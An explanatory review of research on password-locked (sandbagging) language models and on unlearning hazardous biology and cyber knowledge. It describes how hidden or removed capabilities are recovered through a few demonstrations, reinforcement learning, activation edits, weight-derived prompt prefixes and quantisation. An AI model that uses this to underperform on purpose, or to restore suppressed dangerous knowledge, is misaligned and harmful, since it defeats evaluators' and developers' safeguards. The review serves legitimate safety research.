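Refusal training makes a model decline questions, but the answers it does give can still be expert. To get mediocre answers, a developer can fine-tune a strong model to copy the answers of a weaker one, including its mistakes. The weaker model sets the target level, as the players in a rating band do for Maia.

Greenblatt and colleagues built models of this kind and added a password that brings the strong answers back. They wanted to find out which elicitation methods work. A model that does well with the password has the skill, so a method that doesn't bring the skill out has failed. Their password-locked models are also the clearest case of a language model set to a specified lower level, because that level is the performance of another model, which anyone can measure.

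### Building the lock

The training set has two halves. If x is a problem, and weak(x) and strong(x) are the two models' answers to it, the set is

D = {(x, weak(x))} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong(x))}

The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which appeared before and after the problem. In 80% of the weak examples, Greenblatt and colleagues inserted a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish or the opening moves of a chess game. Without these wrong passwords, the model might have learned to answer well whenever the prompt contained an unusual sentence.

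The coding experiment used Deepseek-7B-Coder (seven billion parameters), further trained on GPT-4's solutions, as the strong model and Pythia-1B (one billion) as the weak one. Weak models often made no meaningful attempt at a problem, so the researchers first trained Pythia to imitate the strong model as well as it could. They then trained a fresh copy of Deepseek on both halves of the set. The resulting model wrote code like Pythia's without the password and like Deepseek's with it.

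The same method can give a model more than two skill levels. In a side experiment, some models imitated a weak model by default, a strong one after password A and an intermediate one after password B. The trigger can also be the language of the problem. One model learned to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish, and its lock was as easy to remove as a password lock.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on five tasks:

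| Task | What the model produces | Locked model | Weak model it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | A working program | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Mathematics | A worked solution | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Code critique | An explanation of what is wrong with a program | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| MMLU multiple-choice questions | One letter | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |
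| Applying simple functions to digits | A few digits | A model with 18 million parameters | A version that leaves out half the functions |

For the first four, they used separate problems for locking the models, recovering the skills and measuring the results, so a recovered model could not score well by remembering answers.

### Recovering the skill from examples

The simplest attack is to fine-tune the locked model on correct answers (demonstrations) without the password. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to unlock the model, and 512 worked little better than four. Unlocking it on MMLU took a few hundred.

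Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise. A letter chosen from four carries at most two bits of information. If the weak model gets 30% of the questions right, roughly 30% of the demonstrations match what the locked model would have answered anyway, and give it little reason to change. By contrast, a competent program looks different from a poor one within a few lines.

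Training on a "single demonstration" meant repeating it between 256 and 1,024 times. The researchers also chose the number of repetitions that gave the best test score, which an attacker could do only with some way of marking answers. Even so, each attempt took about an hour on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and evaluating the results used most of the computing.

Recovery also spread between subjects. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others. When one model had locks on both coding and mathematics, demonstrations of either skill helped unlock the other. This happened even when each subject had its own password, though the separate locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, the amount of recovery varied by subject. The locks also spread to subjects that the researchers had left out of the locking data.

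Both results suggest that the model learned something close to one general rule, to answer like the weak model unless told otherwise. If a developer locked virology and chemistry separately, a customer who fine-tuned the model on chemistry could therefore also unlock some of its virology skill.

### When good examples are scarce

On code critiques, fine-tuning on the reference answers never brought the model up to its performance with the password, probably because the strong model had learned to write critiques through reinforcement learning and its critiques had become better than the reference answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's own critiques as demonstrations, the recovered model nearly matched its performance with the password. The earlier shortfall came from the quality of the examples, not from a lock that was harder to remove.

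Poor demonstrations also limited recovery on other tasks. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, an older, weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's level but not to their full ability. Adding more of these answers did not close the gap. Someone without expert knowledge may therefore struggle to recover an expert skill this way, unless they can copy good answers from a textbook or another model.

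An attacker who can recognise good answers but can't write them can use reinforcement learning instead. In one method, expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems in each round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts. After 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts, this recovered most of the lost performance on coding and critiques. Another method, which trained the model to prefer the better of two of its own answers, also worked on these tasks. A typical run took three hours on one chip.

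These methods depend on the locked model sometimes being right. If it solves 10% of the problems, a round of 640 attempts yields about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the next training batch. At one in a thousand, just over half of the rounds yield no correct answers. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this problem in mathematics, where Pythia-1B was so weak that a model trained to imitate it rarely produced correct answers to reinforce. Reinforcement learning also failed on models trained to produce random text when the password was absent.

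This is a problem for anyone who wants a model that is mediocre but still useful. A lower target level makes recovery by trial and error harder, but it also makes the model less useful. A model set to the level of a competent student still gives many right answers that reinforcement learning can build on. An attacker can also combine the two approaches, since training first on a few mediocre demonstrations often made the later reinforcement learning much faster.

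### Larger models and stronger locks

The models in these experiments had at most about seven billion parameters. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) later reported similar results for versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times that size. (Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability in a test.) One team made some of the models underperform unless a trigger was present, and another team tried to identify those models. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every locked model.

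Prompting did not reliably recover the skill. The locked models were harder to detect when they had been trained on a weaker model's actual answers than on answers from a model told to do badly. Imitating a weaker model may therefore give a developer some protection against people who can only prompt the model, as well as a more realistic level of skill.

Taylor and colleagues also trained the locked models on tasks that they already performed normally, and this did not remove the locks. This result need not conflict with the spread between subjects that Greenblatt and colleagues found, because their earlier demonstrations came from subjects where the model was answering badly. Demonstrations of a task that the model already does well leave training little to correct.

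*Exploration Hacking* (2026) also found that demonstrations worked better than reinforcement learning at unlocking Qwen3-14B. About 100 training steps on a smaller model's filtered answers removed a strong coding lock that reinforcement learning could not remove.

Hofstätter and colleagues, in *The Elicitation Game*, tried to make the lock stronger with a technique called circuit breaking. It trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to change when the password is absent, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which used the same technique. In Hofstätter and colleagues' tests, prompting still recovered the hidden multiple-choice skills, with or without circuit breaking. On a coding task, only fine-tuning defeated the stronger lock.

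People who have the weights can also try to change the model's internal activity directly, without fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) did this to eleven password-locked models, starting from about 40 pairs of recordings of the model's activity with and without the password. An attacker who could make those recordings would already know the password and could type it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* avoids needing the password by recording the locked model's activity after supplying the start of its answer. Supplying the start of an answer partly recovers the skill by itself, just as it gets a refusal-trained model to comply.

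### A thin wrapper around an old skill

Perhaps so little training is enough because fine-tuning rarely changes the underlying skill. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that it usually adds a small adjustment on top, which they call a wrapper.

They showed this with small models that counted letters. In one version, a model learned in pretraining to count several letters, but 99.9% of that training was on the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get every answer right by counting a as before and adding one.

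It seems to have done roughly that. The model failed to count b on strings where the pattern no longer held, and a probe could still read the number of a's from its internal activity. When Jain and colleagues deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the model got better at counting a again and worse at its new task. Those neurons had apparently made up most of the wrapper.

Fine-tuning doesn't always leave the old skill intact. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the experiments used rates of a tenth and a hundredth of the pretraining average. At the higher rate, fine-tuning sometimes changed how the model did its original task. A developer could train more aggressively to do lasting damage to a skill, but would probably damage other skills too.

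This explanation fits a password-locked model well because the model has to keep its full ability for prompts that contain the password. The training therefore cannot destroy that ability, and the model only has to learn when to use it.

### Drifting back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a related explanation based on the amount of data. Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning, and they argue that a model trained further retains what it learned from the larger dataset, a tendency they call elasticity.

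Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the fine-tuning data and D₃ a small amount of new data. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both of the older sets less well, at rates that follow

(rate of loss on D₂) / (rate of loss on D₁) ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|

up to a constant factor, where |D| is the size of a set. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the behaviour learned in fine-tuning fades roughly 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring joined to a loose one, where the same pull stretches the loose spring much further.

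The formula is simplified. It describes a model that compresses all three sets together, whereas real training goes through them in order. The proof also assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of one behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more examples of the first behaviour started with higher scores but lost them faster. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. The effect grew with model size among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also grew with the amount of pretraining among versions of the small model TinyLlama that differed mainly in how much text they were trained on.

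The second round of training pushed the models towards the opposite behaviour, so it is unsurprising that their scores fell. Only the change in the speed of the fall suggests a pull towards pretraining, and there are other possible explanations, such as that a model with a very high score has further to fall.

An odd result from Greenblatt and colleagues may be better evidence that a lock can loosen by itself. When they fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, scores rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. Those answers were no better than what the locked models already produced, so the models had nothing to learn from them. It seems that any disturbance can restore a little of a locked model's old ability. In the digit task, the effect appeared only in models locked by fine-tuning, not in models that had learned the lock from the start, though the researchers call this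 finding preliminary.

It is less clear whether longer locking would help. Ji and colleagues found that more fine-tuning led to a faster reversal, but in the digit task, models locked with more data were harder to unlock. However, the first experiment measured how quickly a score fell, while the second counted the examples needed to restore a skill.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

Both accounts imply that restoring a skill should take much less information than teaching it. Researchers can check this by measuring excess description length, which adds up what a model learns from each example. According to Donoway and colleagues, the first examples contribute the most when training elicits a skill, and each later one adds less. The contribution per example can instead rise for a while when training teaches a skill, because the model must learn several pieces before it can use them.

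Learning the format of an answer can obscure this difference. If answers are supposed to begin with "The answer is", a model learns to write that within a few examples, which produces rapid early progress even if it can't do the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

Donoway and colleagues also studied how much information training can put into a limited number of parameters. A common way to fine-tune a model is to train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. The add-on starts to do worse than full fine-tuning when it has to absorb too much information. This happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. For an add-on with a million parameters, that is 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and more than a million for teaching. They don't yet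 have a theory that explains these values.

The most persuasive test changed what the model knew beforehand. Donoway and colleagues taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, in one notation before training it on a task that used the skill. Training on the task had previously looked like teaching but now looked like elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the task was the same, the difference came from the model's prior knowledge. The measure also fell to nearly zero when the researchers shuffled the answers at random, which left nothing general to learn.

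A developer using this measure on a capped model would need to focus the questions on the capped subject. If virology makes up 2% of a general test and training saves one bit on each virology question, the average gain is only 0.02 bits per question, which is easy to overlook. So far the measure covers only training on examples, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning would need further work.

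### Does fine-tuning teach the skill again?

The locked models probably kept their skill, rather than losing it and learning it again from the demonstrations. A coding model can recover after seeing the solution to one problem, but a single program doesn't contain the knowledge needed to solve thousands of others. Similarly, a lesson in algebra doesn't teach geometry. The password also shows that the skill was there all along.

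The objection is stronger when a model has no password, because nobody can confirm that the skill survived. Jain and colleagues tested this case using small models trained on simple children's stories. Some learned in pretraining to write stories with a plot twist, and the researchers then fine-tuned them to stop. A comparison model was trained without any twist stories. All the models then received the same training in writing twists, and a separate model judged how many of their stories contained one.

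One of the fine-tuning methods reduced twists to the comparison model's level at both of the learning rates tested, which makes for a fair race:

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the skill in fine-tuning, first learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Lost the skill in fine-tuning, second learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
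| Never had the skill | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models started from the same score, but the two that had once had the skill reached 44% or more within 30 steps, while the comparison model took about 300. Nearly all the percentages are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, so they may come from very small samples, and the exact ratios mean little. The comparison model had caught up by 3,000 steps. Plot twists are simple to learn, so even if the skill had been perfectly removed, a model would have relearned it quickly.

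Another version of the objection is that the skill may survive only because the researchers added the lock by fine-tuning, which may produce only shallow locks. A model that learned its lock from the beginning might be much harder to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with the digit task. Each problem named some functions from a set of 32, and the model had to apply them one after another to four digits. In the weak answers, 16 of the 32 functions left the digits unchanged.

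Some of the models learned the full task first and the lock afterwards. Others started from random weights and learned both together. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level, so a lock built in from the start is somewhat harder to remove. But the number needed was still small, and all the models eventually recovered. Early locking probably helped so little because the training set still contained the strong answers. Data filtering goes further by removing them.

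### How far the results carry over

Password-locked models are artificial, and some of their features make them easy to unlock. The researchers trained them to give excellent answers after the password, so that skill may be easier to bring out than one a model picked up in pretraining. The rule the models learned is also simple. Taylor and colleagues warn that it might be harder to elicit full performance from a model that underperforms for its own reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not use any of the techniques designed to make a model resist fine-tuning.

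A developer building a real cap could train only on weak answers, with no password. This would remove the most obvious way to restore the skill, but the story-writing models also had no password and recovered quickly. Using a bigger model is unlikely to help, since one demonstration was enough to restore the skill in a 70-billion-parameter model, and larger models reverted faster in Ji and colleagues' experiments.

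Most of the evidence comes from tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Dual-use skills often involve long projects with no quick way to tell whether the work is right. Good demonstrations of such work are rare, and reinforcement learning needs a reliable grade, so recovering these skills could take much more effort, though none of these experiments measured how much.

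This kind of lock offers little protection to a company that sells fine-tuning. A customer could remove it with a handful of correct solutions to ordinary problems, which a filter for harmful material would not flag. A tester who is allowed to fine-tune could remove it the same way. The lock offers even less protection once the weights are public.

A password lock is more useful against people who can only send prompts, because it gives them a model at a chosen skill level instead of one that refuses. It is uncertain how well the lock would resist prompt-based attacks. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their models resist jailbreaks, and Hofstätter and colleagues recovered some locked skills with prompts alone. If the password leaks, anyone can use it, although a developer could avoid this by storing the key in a removable part of the weights.

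## Unlearning: removing knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning is an attempt to remove a skill by changing a trained model's weights until it behaves as though the relevant material had never been in its training data. A password-locked model, by contrast, keeps its full skill for anyone who has the password. Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy, to delete someone's data without retraining the whole model, and later applied it to hazardous knowledge.

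Most methods need two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject that the model should lose, and the retain set covers what it should keep. Training then minimises

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

where L_forget is high while the model still shows the unwanted knowledge, L_retain is high if the model has changed in other ways, and α is the weight the developer gives to preserving everything else. The methods differ mainly in how they define L_forget.

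### A test for hazardous knowledge

The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published in 2024. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used its 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%, which is the score developers aim for. A score far below 25% would suggest that the model still has the knowledge, since it can consistently avoid the right answers only if it can recognise them.

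Because some guesses are right, the score s overstates what a model knows. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

s = k + 0.25 × (1 − k), so k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

Zephyr-7B, the open-weight model in several of these experiments, scores 64.4% on the biology questions, which corresponds to knowing about 53% of the answers. A score of 30% corresponds to knowing about 7%.

### RMU: scrambling the internal activity

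Li and colleagues also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on a model's activations. The developer picks one layer of the network and a random direction u that has no particular meaning. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, write the objective as

L = ‖h(x_f) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x_f) and h(x_r) are the model's activations for a passage from the forget set and one from the retain set, h₀ is the original model's activations, c sets the length of the target, and ‖…‖² is a squared distance. Training repeats two steps:

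1. The model reads a hazardous passage, and training moves its activations towards the meaningless target c × u.
2. The model reads a harmless passage, and training penalises any difference from the original model's activations.

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, and a hazardous passage produced (3, 1) when the target was (0, 5). The squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25. An update that moved the activations to (1, 4) would cut it to 2, lowering the loss by 23. If the same update moved a harmless passage from (2, 2) to (2, 1), it would add α × 1 to the loss. The total loss would therefore fall if α were 10 but rise if α were 30.

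The later layers then receive almost no information about the hazardous passage. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%, while its score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Łucki and colleagues note that the model writes gibberish when a prompt touches on the hazardous subject, so RMU doesn't turn it into a mediocre biologist.

### NPO: making the answers less likely

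A more direct approach is to run training backwards on the forget set, lowering the probability of each unwanted answer. Because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, training keeps lowering the probability long after the answer has become extremely rare, and eventually wrecks the model.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. Let r be the probability that the model now gives an unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The forget loss is the average over the forget set of

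(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β controls how quickly the push weakens. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its slope, which sets the strength of the push on the answer's log-probability, is

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the strength is 1. For an answer of 50 tokens and a β of 0.1, once every token is 10% less likely than at the start, r is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and the strength is 0.74. Once every token is half as likely as at the start, the strength is 0.06. Developers usually add a retain loss as well.

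In the experiments by Łucki and colleagues, NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score about as much as RMU did, to 29.5%, but lowered its MMLU score more, to 52.1%.

### Hidden knowledge or retaught knowledge

A score near 25% may mean that the knowledge is gone, or that it is still in the weights but ordinary questions don't elicit it. Fine-tuning the model on the forget set and measuring how fast the score recovers doesn't show which is true, because the fine-tuning may teach the facts again.

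Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separated the two by testing on facts that the fine-tuning did not contain. Under their strict definition, a fact is removed only if the weights would have come out the same had the fact been different. For example, if someone could tell from the unlearned weights that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 and not 1949, the information would still be there.

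Their test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune it on four-fifths of the facts, 628 questions in all.
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

A model that had really lost the facts would gain nothing on the last group. If its score recovers, the fine-tuning must have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger compared the result with the original model after the same fine-tuning:

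recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy / original model's accuracy

RMU and two other unlearning methods were tested on Llama 3 8B, using historical dates, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The recovery rate was above 88% whenever unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The historical dates remained recoverable even when more aggressive unlearning with RMU had reduced the model's accuracy on retained material to 25%.

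The recovery rate slightly overstates the result because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or roughly 80% of the original model's lead over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have been recovered.

Unlearning appeared more successful on facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years of invented people and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% with two of the three methods but stayed high with RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Some popular unlearning tests begin by teaching a model invented facts, so they probably make the methods look more durable than they would be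 on virology.

A low recovery rate in this test would not prove that the facts were removed, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others. The test also applies only to separate facts. A skill such as coding is hard to divide into independent halves, and dual-use expertise is partly a skill of that kind.

### Ten examples

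Łucki and colleagues asked how little data would do. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on examples from the retain set, which by design contains none of the hazardous material. For comparison, they included a version that they had trained to refuse questions on the subject. They scored each model by the option it considered most likely, so a refusal did not count as a wrong answer. Ten examples were enough to restore most of the lost score:

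| Training | Biology score before the ten examples | Biology score after | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered completely. Ten harmless passages cannot teach a model hundreds of facts about dangerous biology, so nearly all of that knowledge must have survived RMU. As with password locks, the fine-tuning only had to undo a shallow change that suppressed the knowledge. By this measure, RMU was less durable than refusal training. NPO was more durable than RMU but did more damage to the model's general knowledge.

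Filtering customers' uploads for hazardous material would not prevent this. Unlearning holds up better against people who can only send prompts, but not reliably. Deeb and Roger cite work in which people jailbroke an RMU model by hand, although it had resisted many automated attacks. Łucki and colleagues used the weights and six test questions to find a piece of text that, when placed before a question, raised the RMU model's biology score to 53.9%. Finding such text requires access to the weights, but anyone who can send prompts can then use it. Even with this text, the model's written answers were often wrong, so the multiple-choice score probably overstates how useful they would have been.

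### Related and unrelated fine-tuning

Later work shows that no single number describes how durable unlearning is. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared 12 methods under two kinds of further training. One used text from the forget set, for 100 steps of four passages each. The other used tasks unrelated to biology, for 250 steps of 32 examples each. All the experiments ran on one server with eight graphics cards.

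Among the methods without special protection, those that lower the probability of answers, such as NPO, generally resisted related training better than those that scramble activations, such as RMU. With unrelated training the order could reverse. The WMDP scores for Qwen2.5-14B show how far apart the two can be:

| Further training | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| Text from the forget set | 69% | 79% |
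| School mathematics | 60% | 32% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 70% | 35% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 53% | 36% |

A customer with no interest in biology who fine-tuned the NPO model to compare sentences would have restored as much of its skill in biology as someone who trained it on biology. This may be because NPO had partly broken the model's ability to answer questions of any kind, so that practice at answering repaired that ability and restored its skill in biology along with its other skills. The NPO model solved none of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, while the RMU model solved 90% of them.

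Differences in the models and data may explain why RMU resisted unrelated training despite the ten-example result. Łucki and colleagues used a retain set meant to be close in subject to the hazardous material, as general biology is, whereas Fan and colleagues used sentence comparisons and film reviews, which are much less related. Łucki and colleagues also tried several sample sizes and kinds of text, while Fan and colleagues used one learning rate throughout. An attacker would choose whatever works best, so the ten-example result is the better guide to RMU's weakest point.

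Forgotten material can also return without any training. People often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so it can run on cheaper hardware. When Fan and colleagues compressed a model that had unlearned the contents of some books through NPO, its score on those books rose from 2.1 to 30.3. Compression hardly changed the WMDP scores.

### Why the knowledge returns, and methods that resist it

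In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on how a model's activations vary. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which they varied most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. The dominant directions seem to represent what many passages have in common, such as their topic, and the minor ones what is particular to each passage.

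Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and fine-tuning on related text often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor directions recovered much less. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that T steps of fine-tuning reverse along a direction with variance σ² is roughly

1 − e^(−c × σ² × T)

where c is a constant. If enough steps have passed to reverse 95% of the change along a dominant direction, the share along a direction with a hundredth of the variance is about 3%. Reversing 95% there would take 100 times as many steps.

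Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss, which pushes the change into the minor ones. They got the best results by combining this with two earlier techniques. One, MLP Breaking, makes the output of certain layers as unlike the original output as possible. The other, CIR, filters shared directions out of each update to the weights. They tested the models in the same way as Deeb and Roger, by fine-tuning on 80% of the removed facts and testing on the rest, and allowed up to 100 passes through the data. These are the results for biology:

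| Method | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after fine-tuning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| NPO | 25.9% | 66.7% | 51.9% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| The same, aimed at minor directions | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The method in the last row is a large improvement on those from 2024. After the attack, the model did little better on the held-out facts than one that had never known them, and it had lost almost nothing on MMLU. However, most of the improvement came from the earlier techniques, and the extra step did not always give the best result. On cybersecurity, a version that instead made the unlearning less sensitive to small changes in the weights scored 28.5% after the attack, compared with 31.6% with the extra step (lower is better).

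The evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. The biology set had only 144 questions, so the attacker trained on the facts behind about 115 of them and the test used the remaining 29 or so. Xiao and colleagues chose the number of directions to remove partly by looking at scores after the attack. With two directions instead of eight, the biology score after fine-tuning was 36.7%. The researchers did not test jailbreaks or compression, or train the model on thousands of biology papers, as a determined attacker might.

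Choi and colleagues changed the optimiser, the part of training that turns a loss into weight updates. They used a spectral update, which treats each matrix of weights as a whole, whereas the usual optimisers adjust each weight separately. It splits the desired change into independent directions and gives them all equal strength, so that a few strong ones no longer dominate. This may help for the same reason that aiming at minor directions does, although Choi and colleagues give a different justification, based on how these networks scale their inputs.

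On WMDP, adding spectral updates to NPO lowered the biology score from 51% to 41% and slightly raised the MMLU score. With RMU, the change was small. Choi and colleagues tested relearning only on invented facts that they had first taught to small models by fine-tuning. The attacker trained the models on a tenth of the forgotten data, and spectral updates made the rest harder to extract under every method the researchers tried. Because the models had learned those facts in fine-tuning, the result is only weak evidence about knowledge from pretraining.

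Tests of other defences have used similarly small attacks. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained models so that toxic and harmless continuations of a prompt produced indistinguishable activations. They report that their method resisted relearning better than earlier ones, but the attacker had only 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones, and the models had at most about two billion parameters. Toxic language is also more a habit than a body of knowledge, so a model may be able to lose it without losing any facts.

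Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed the field up to mid-2026. They distinguish suppressing a behaviour, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, which would leave a model equivalent to one trained without the material. They consider true forgetting the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge, but none of the families of methods they reviewed achieved it. Distilling an unlearned model into a new one and filtering the training data may come closer, but both require training a new model.

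### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers try to make the removal last by training the model against simulated attacks. Tampering attack resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds on RMU. In each round of training, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model to recover the knowledge, and the developer then adjusts the original weights so that the attack would have recovered less. After many rounds, fine-tuning should restore the knowledge only slowly. Representation noising (RepNoise), also from 2024, adds noise to the activations associated with harmful content throughout the network.

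In the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, TAR's unlearning effect weakened less than plain RMU's under both related and unrelated training. But TAR also reduced the model's ability to follow instructions and solve problems in writing, which is consistent with the loss of general knowledge in TamperBench.

The protection also depends on the attacker using a training method that the developer rehearsed. Deeb and Roger point out that TAR's creators found it vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on, a method so common that an attacker might defeat TAR without trying to. Łucki and colleagues describe TAR as stopping some fine-tuning attacks and having no effect on others.

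RepNoise did no better under a thorough test. Deeb and Roger took a model supplied by RepNoise's creators and fine-tuned it with many combinations of learning rate and number of passes. The best combination raised its accuracy on held-out facts to the level the original model reached after fine-tuning. The computing needed for recovery rose in proportion to the number of settings tried, but was still far less than teaching the subject from scratch would take. Any claim that a model withstands a certain number of training steps therefore needs to specify how many settings the testers tried.

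### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

A developer who wants a model to be excellent in general but weak at one subject needs unlearning to leave closely related knowledge intact. MMLU is a poor check on this because most of its 57 subjects are far from the forget set. Choi and colleagues also used RWKU, which tests whether models unlearn what they know about famous people and separately measures whether they keep knowledge closely related to each person.

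| Llama-3-8B | Target knowledge | Neighbouring knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| RMU | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| NPO with spectral updates | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| RMU with spectral updates | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

RMU removed most of the target knowledge but also nearly half of the closely related knowledge, and the MMLU score barely reflected this loss. NPO preserved the related knowledge but left much of the target knowledge in place. Spectral updates reduced this trade-off but did not eliminate it. In virology, the related knowledge would include vaccine research and diagnostics, which a developer would especially want the model to stay good at. Separating target from related knowledge may be even harder there, because the same facts about a virus are used in both harmful and beneficial work.

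Multiple-choice tests can hide another kind of damage. Fan and colleagues gave a WMDP question to two models, one unlearned with NPO and the other with RMU. When given answer options, both models chose the same wrong one, which would count as successful unlearning. When asked for a written answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote a nonsensical sentence. In the multiple-choice version, NPO had lowered the probabilities of all four options, while RMU had mainly changed their ranking.

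Across the whole test, the original Llama-3-8B's written answers contained the correct fact 70% of the time, compared with 2% after NPO and 16% after RMU. NPO did much better on this measure only because its model could no longer write a sentence, and so could not state the fact. On Qwen2.5-14B, the two methods left similar MMLU scores, 72% for NPO and 76% for RMU, even though NPO had destroyed the model's ability to solve school mathematics problems.

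### Whether unlearning comes in doses

Nearly all of this research aims to remove the knowledge completely. A developer who wants a mediocre model would want to stop partway, and could leave more of the knowledge in place by raising α in the general objective or training for fewer steps. Intermediate scores do occur. For example, Choi and colleagues obtained 41% and 51% with NPO on WMDP.

Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, deliberately varied the amount of unlearning. They wanted a simulated beginner for human students to teach, one more stable than a model prompted to act like a novice. They collected 2,074 multiple-choice questions about the programming language Python and chose 16 common topics for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to unlearn. The training pushed the model away from the right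 answers and towards plausible wrong ones. To vary the amount of unlearning, they used between 10% and 50% of the questions on those topics, then tested the model on 730 other questions about the same topics.

Accuracy fell gradually as the dose increased. The original model answered about 85% of questions correctly. It scored around 75% after a dose of 10%, and below 50% at doses of 40% or more. The pattern held over five repetitions with different random seeds. The test questions were new to the model, so the loss must have spread across each topic, beyond the questions used in training.

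This is the closest that unlearning has come to a strength setting, but the dose doesn't directly set a skill level. Someone who wanted a simulated pupil who scores 60% would have to try several doses and measure the results, much as one calibrates a chess engine. It is also unclear whether the errors resemble a beginner's, because Song and colleagues did not compare them with real students' errors. They leave a comparison with prompting to future work.

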